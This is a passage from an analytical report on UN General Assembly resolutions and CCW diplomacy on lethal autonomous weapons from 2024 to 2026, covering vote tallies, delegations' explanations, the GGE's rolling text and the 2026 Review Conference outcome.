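Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine had neither opposed the 2023 resolution nor abstained on it. The paragraph votes show what had changed. All six supported the paragraph on the need for a comprehensive approach and the one affirming that human rights law applies. On the New York talks and the calls for a treaty, five abstained and Poland voted no, joining Russia and Belarus in opposing the talks. Poland probably switched to abstaining in the plenary, where each of the six paragraphs it had opposed drew one fewer vote against and one more abstention.

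None of the six appears in Reaching Critical Will's list of states that explained their votes. That list is incomplete, as it also omits Russia. The United States also spoke for a group of states that may have included some of the six. Article 36 suggests that worry about armed conflict and a wish to keep military "options" open could explain the geographical pattern. I find this persuasive, since Ukraine was at war and the other five are NATO members on the alliance's eastern side. It would also help explain why a paragraph about a treaty troubled them more than one about human rights.

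### How the critics explained themselves

Russia repeated its charge that the sponsors wanted to undermine the GGE. In the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), the delegate accused them of launching a parallel discussion "under the pretext of ensuring inclusivity" and saw no "added value" in meeting in New York. He argued that the GGE already covered every relevant issue and was open to states outside the CCW and to other interested bodies.

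The argument about openness was fair for states, because any government could attend the GGE as an observer. Within days, Russia weakened the argument as it applied to other participants by insisting on limits for observers at the CCW's annual meeting, in the dispute that Varella described.

Russia also opposed "artificial deadlines", although the only deadline in the resolution was one that CCW members, including Russia, had accepted for the GGE. Its complaint about terminology was stronger, because the sponsors switched between "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and "autonomous weapons systems", which could complicate efforts in Geneva to agree on what the talks were about.

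India gave similar reasons for abstaining. In *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster 79 UNGA First Committee* (2024), its Permanent Mission to the UN again objected to duplicated effort and argued that human rights law and international criminal law are outside the Committee's subject matter. India did not explain why it had moved from no to abstention. It even voted for the paragraph noting the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty.

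### Two days in May 2025

The consultations took place at UN headquarters on 12 and 13 May 2025. Guterres and Spoljaric sent video messages, and Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, spoke at the opening, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (2025). Reaching Critical Will's list of speakers includes 38 UN member states, the European Union, the Holy See and more than a dozen civil society groups.

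The leading critics, China, India, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, all spoke in the session on the GGE's work. Of the six, only Russia also spoke in one of the sessions on particular themes, the one on law. None of the other states that had voted against the resolution or abstained in the plenary spoke in its own name, though some may have attended without speaking. It is hard to establish what the critics objected to at the meeting, because the UN published a written statement from only one of them, Iran.

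The themes included several that the GGE had largely left out:

- **Human rights:** Alex Moorehead of the UN human rights office briefed the session on law. Austria and Stop Killer Robots also held a side event on the subject, where Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic presented a new report.
- **Security:** The UN Institute for Disarmament Research and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime provided speakers. Fifteen states took part, more than on any other theme.
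- **Ethics:** Thompson Chengeta of Liverpool John Moores University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences opened the discussion. Nine states followed, seven of them sponsors of the resolution.

The sponsors had broadened the agenda, but they discussed the new subjects mostly with one another and with campaigners. They also had mixed success in bringing in new participants. Article 36 had hoped to hear more from the Caribbean Community and the Pacific, but no member of the Caribbean Community appears on the list of speakers, and Kiribati is the only Pacific island state on it. Seven African states spoke, including Malawi, Nigeria and Zimbabwe.

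In den Bosch was the main link between the New York meeting and the GGE in Geneva. He briefed the meeting on the GGE's progress, heard 22 states and the European Union respond, and spoke again at the end of the session. The Assembly had not asked the participants for a report or recommendations, so the GGE had no agreed document from New York to consider. It was largely up to in den Bosch whether anything he had heard there would be added to the rolling text.

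## The 2025 resolution and the Geneva decision of 2026

Austria and 20 other states tabled their third draft, L.41, on 14 October 2025, five months after the talks in New York. They did not ask for more talks there. The draft has four operative paragraphs, down from twelve in 2024, two of which concern the CCW. It became resolution 80/57.

### What the Assembly asked for

The General Assembly makes its main request in operative paragraph 3 of the resolution, where it calls on the CCW's members to work towards completing the GGE's elements for an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations". In paragraph 2 it stresses the urgent need to address autonomous weapons within the purposes of the CCW and asks for more states to join that treaty. In paragraph 1 it encourages states to "conduct further exchanges" on the full range of concerns, but sets no date, place or format. In paragraph 4 it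 puts the subject on the agenda for 2026.

Unlike 79/62, the new resolution neither provides for a meeting in New York nor sets a deadline for the GGE. In the preamble, the sponsors praised the GGE's "substantial progress" and called the rolling text, the Chair's running draft, "a significant milestone".

The passage on a treaty became both more specific and more cautious. The Assembly noted that the Secretary-General had called for negotiations on a legally binding instrument that follows the two-tier approach. It then added his remark that the work in the CCW "is moving in the right direction". Governments that wanted a treaty and those that preferred to leave the matter to the talks in Geneva could therefore both quote the paragraph in support.

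Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) calls the text "a modest approach" and repeats the campaign's 2024 complaint that the sponsors had not called for negotiations to begin. The campaign also regretted that there would be no second round of consultations.

### Why the sponsors turned back to Geneva

The sponsors could probably have won a vote for more talks. In 2024, 136 states supported the paragraph that arranged the New York consultations. In 2025, the Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold three days of informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva. The Netherlands and South Korea had proposed those exchanges in a separate resolution.

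Timing better explains why the sponsors did not seek another meeting in New York. The GGE's mandate ran out in 2026, and the Review Conference that November could replace it with a mandate to negotiate. Austria's delegate, Caroline Wörgötter, introduced the draft to the First Committee on 24 October 2025. She said that it encouraged the GGE's ongoing work and that a legal framework "with clear red lines" remained an Austrian priority (Republic of Austria, 2025). Another New York meeting would have given Russia a new reason to complain of a rival process in the year when the sponsors needed its consent.

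In the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), Russia's delegate dismisses the first meeting, the May consultations, as a repetition of well-known positions by a limited number of states. Stop Killer Robots counted 96 states in attendance, about half the UN's members, so the complaint about numbers was exaggerated. The complaint about repetition is harder to dismiss because most of the 96 did not speak.

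### The rolling text and the 42 states

The sponsors also had more material from Geneva to work with than in 2023. Since 2024 the GGE's Chair, Robert in den Bosch, had been drafting elements of an instrument, known as the rolling text, which he took to the group's sessions and revised. Important versions date from May 2025, December 2025 and the start of the group's final session on 31 August 2026. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that he presented his latest changes online to the CCW's observers in January 2026.

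The drawback of a running draft was that a state that disliked its direction could keep asking for changes until the last day, because no part of the text was settled until every state had agreed.

On 5 September 2025, Brazil read out a joint statement in the GGE on behalf of 42 states. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes the main points. The 42 states considered the rolling text unfinished but a "sufficient basis for negotiations", and said they were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW". They invited all other members to join them.

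The statement took a position on a particular text, so it was more definite than anything the sponsors had put into a resolution. It was also limited, because in the quoted passages the 42 spoke of "an instrument" without saying it had to be binding, and they wanted to negotiate inside the CCW, under its consensus rule.

Automated Decision Research counted 46 states that had taken this position by the end of 2025. Another 26 did so at the GGE's session in March 2026, where the African Group spoke in favor of a binding instrument. Four more joined when Brazil read an updated statement at the final session. That brought the total to 76 states, including 70 CCW members, a majority of the treaty's 128.

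Support for a binding instrument was weaker among the most active governments. Austria and Brazil were among the five most active delegations in March, together with Russia, Pakistan and the United States. Of the 26 most active countries, 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position. The same organisation counted 130 supporters across the UN as a whole.

### Who sponsored the draft

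According to the United Nations record, the draft had 21 sponsors when Austria tabled it, and ten more joined later: Armenia, Barbados, Cabo Verde, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Honduras, the State of Palestine, Trinidad and Tobago, and Vanuatu. The total of 31 was three more than in 2024 but well below the 43 of 2023.

The group had also become less European, and after Croatia, Cyprus and Norway left, Belgium was its only NATO member. Cuba, Tonga and Venezuela were among the new sponsors of the draft as tabled. Twelve of the 31 sponsors were Latin American or Caribbean and four were from the Pacific, including New Zealand. Africa still had only two, Cabo Verde and Sierra Leone, but the African Group came out in favour of a binding instrument a few months later, so the number of sponsors is evidently a poor measure of African support.

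A separate United Nations library record for the adopted resolution adds twelve "additional sponsors", among them China and Russia. This is almost certainly a cataloguing error, since China abstained on the resolution and Russia voted against it. Five of the twelve (Colombia, Guatemala, Mexico, the Philippines and Venezuela) had already sponsored the draft and had no reason to sign again. The record's note also cites the Assembly's 51st meeting, but the vote took place at the 52nd. The names probably belong to another resolution.

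### The votes

The First Committee approved the draft on 6 November by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The plenary adopted it on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names the states that did not support it in the plenary:

- **Against:** Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States.
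- **Abstaining:** Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

Yes votes fell by two from 2024, but seven fewer states took part, so the share voting yes rose from 90 to 93 per cent, the highest of the three years. Eight states that had abstained in 2024 neither abstained nor voted no in 2025: Estonia, Fiji, India, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Syria and Ukraine. They either voted yes or missed the vote, and at least some probably voted yes. Six eastern European states had abstained in 2024 over the New York talks, and only Poland abstained again after the sponsors dropped those talks.

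Argentina, by contrast, had wanted a new CCW protocol in 2023 but now abstained on a text that only pointed towards negotiations.

The United States, Iran and Russia asked for votes, and delegations voted separately on 11 of the 17 paragraphs. The table uses Reaching Critical Will's figures for votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

| Subject of the paragraph | First Committee | Plenary |
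|---|---|---|
| The 2023 and 2024 resolutions | 144-1-9 | 146-1-9 |
| International law, including human rights law, applies | 140-0-9 | 147-0-9 |
| Humanitarian, legal, security and ethical concerns | 144-0-8 | 150-0-8 |
| Risks to peace and security, including an arms race | 143-0-8 | 149-0-8 |
| Earlier UN resolutions on military technology | 140-2-8 | 145-2-9 |
| Contributions by civil society and others | 142-0-8 | 146-0-8 |
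| The Secretary-General's calls for a treaty | 135-3-14 | 140-3-14 |
| His report and the New York consultations | 137-1-15 | 141-1-15 |
| Operative 1: a comprehensive approach, further exchanges | 142-0-10 | 147-0-10 |
| Operative 3: completing the elements, "with a view to future negotiations" | 135-5-13 | 138-5-14 |
| Operative 4: agenda item for 2026 | 140-4-8 | 145-4-8 |

Operative paragraph 3 drew the most votes against, even though it concerns only the CCW. In 2024, nobody asked for a vote on the paragraphs about the CCW and the GGE, and the resistance centred on the meeting in New York. At least some of the critics, then, objected not only to meeting in New York but also to negotiating in the CCW, the forum they said they preferred.

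No delegation called for a vote on the paragraph praising the rolling text, and no state voted against the paragraph on human rights law, which India had opposed in 2023 and 2024.

### Why the United States changed its vote

The United States voted yes in 2023 and 2024 but voted no in 2025, alongside Russia. The United States explained its vote separately in the Committee, while the United Kingdom spoke for a group of states.

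The United States' reasons are clearest from what it told the Committee about the Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI, on which it also changed its vote from yes to no. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Klare connects this warning with President Trump's aim of American dominance in AI.

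The change in US government policy probably did more to turn the United States against L.41 than the words "future negotiations". Those words would have given it a more specific reason to oppose the text, since it had also opposed a negotiating mandate in 2024. But it voted against the Dutch resolution too, which the Netherlands told the Committee presumed no "fixed endpoint", so softer wording from Austria might not have kept the American vote. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against both resolutions, while Belarus opposed only L.41.

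### The experts' report of September 2026

The GGE held its last session under the old mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had described the coming Review Conference as an "inflection point", and both sides knew that the conference would start from the group's report. On 25 August, the Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross committee had jointly declared that the GGE's work "forms an ideal basis" for negotiations.

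The talks ran over into Saturday, 5 September, when the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that 128 states had reached consensus. In his announcement, reported in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), he called it an important step in regulating these weapons. According to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the text defines lethal autonomous weapons systems, which states had not managed to do by 2023.

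The figure of 128 is the CCW's entire membership, not a count of governments that endorsed the text. Some supporters of a treaty thought too much had been given up. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) calls the report "heavily watered-down" and blames both countries for weakening it. The 76 states that wanted to negotiate on the basis of the elements had also been referring to versions from before the final week. The African Group explicitly called the text as it stood on the Monday "a sufficient foundation".

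Austria continued to press for regulation. In her September speech to the General Assembly, its foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, warned of a "Terminator" scenario and called for clear international rules, as Heute's *Meinl-Reisinger warnt bei UN vor "Terminator"-Szenario* (2026) reports. In October the First Committee approved another resolution on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 votes in favour, seven more than L.41 had received at the same stage.

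### The Review Conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, chaired by the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, met in Geneva from 16 November. In a video message, Guterres urged the delegates to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). Russia blocked the agenda on the first day.

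The supporters of a treaty had a concrete proposal, to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A clear majority backed it early in the week, and a dozen states would have accepted a deadline of one year. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the tally halfway through the conference. Løvold describes how the wording changed after that:

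| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
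| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By 2:00 on Saturday the supporters had already given up any assurance that the result would be a treaty. Russia then reportedly objected to the verb "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both were removed. The head of its delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. Løvold plainly favours a treaty, and because the meeting was closed, parts of his account rest on what delegates said in the corridors.

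News reports agree with Løvold on the outcome but differ on which countries were responsible. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports a commitment to develop regulations by 2028 and attributes the weaker result to Russia. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also names the United States, and adds that states left open whether future measures would be legally binding. The United States had opposed a specific negotiating mandate, but in Løvold's account of the final hours, Russia made the last objections.

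The GGE therefore has about two more years and a slightly stronger task, which is to draft the instrument itself and not only its elements. Its members must still agree by consensus, and the result may still be non-binding. The sponsors had won the votes of 138 states in the Assembly for "future negotiations", but in Geneva they could not overcome Russia's opposition to the word "negotiate".

### How the sponsors judged the result

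Meinl-Reisinger called the outcome "disappointing" and said it did not reflect the urgency of the matter. She said Austria had fought for a stronger negotiating position and would continue its efforts, according to Al Bayan's *النمسا تطالب بقواعد واضحة لأسلحة الذكاء الاصطناعي والروبوتات القاتلة* (2026).

Switzerland, another core sponsor, sounded much happier. Its foreign ministry welcomed a mandate "to begin drafting an instrument" and called it a "significant step forward", in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Both governments had favoured treaty negotiations at the Vienna conference in 2024, but Switzerland had also chaired the Review Conference and would have found it awkward to call the result a failure.

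On 30 November the foreign affairs committee of Austria's lower house unanimously asked Meinl-Reisinger to keep working, particularly within the UN, for a binding ban on autonomous weapons that lack human control over targeting and the use of force. The committee also wanted a legal framework for all other autonomous weapons and a common EU position, according to APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus* (2026). The Greens argued that Austria would be more credible abroad if it passed a ban at home first. Gudrun Kugler of the conservative ÖVP agreed with their core demands but had reservations about Austria acting alone.
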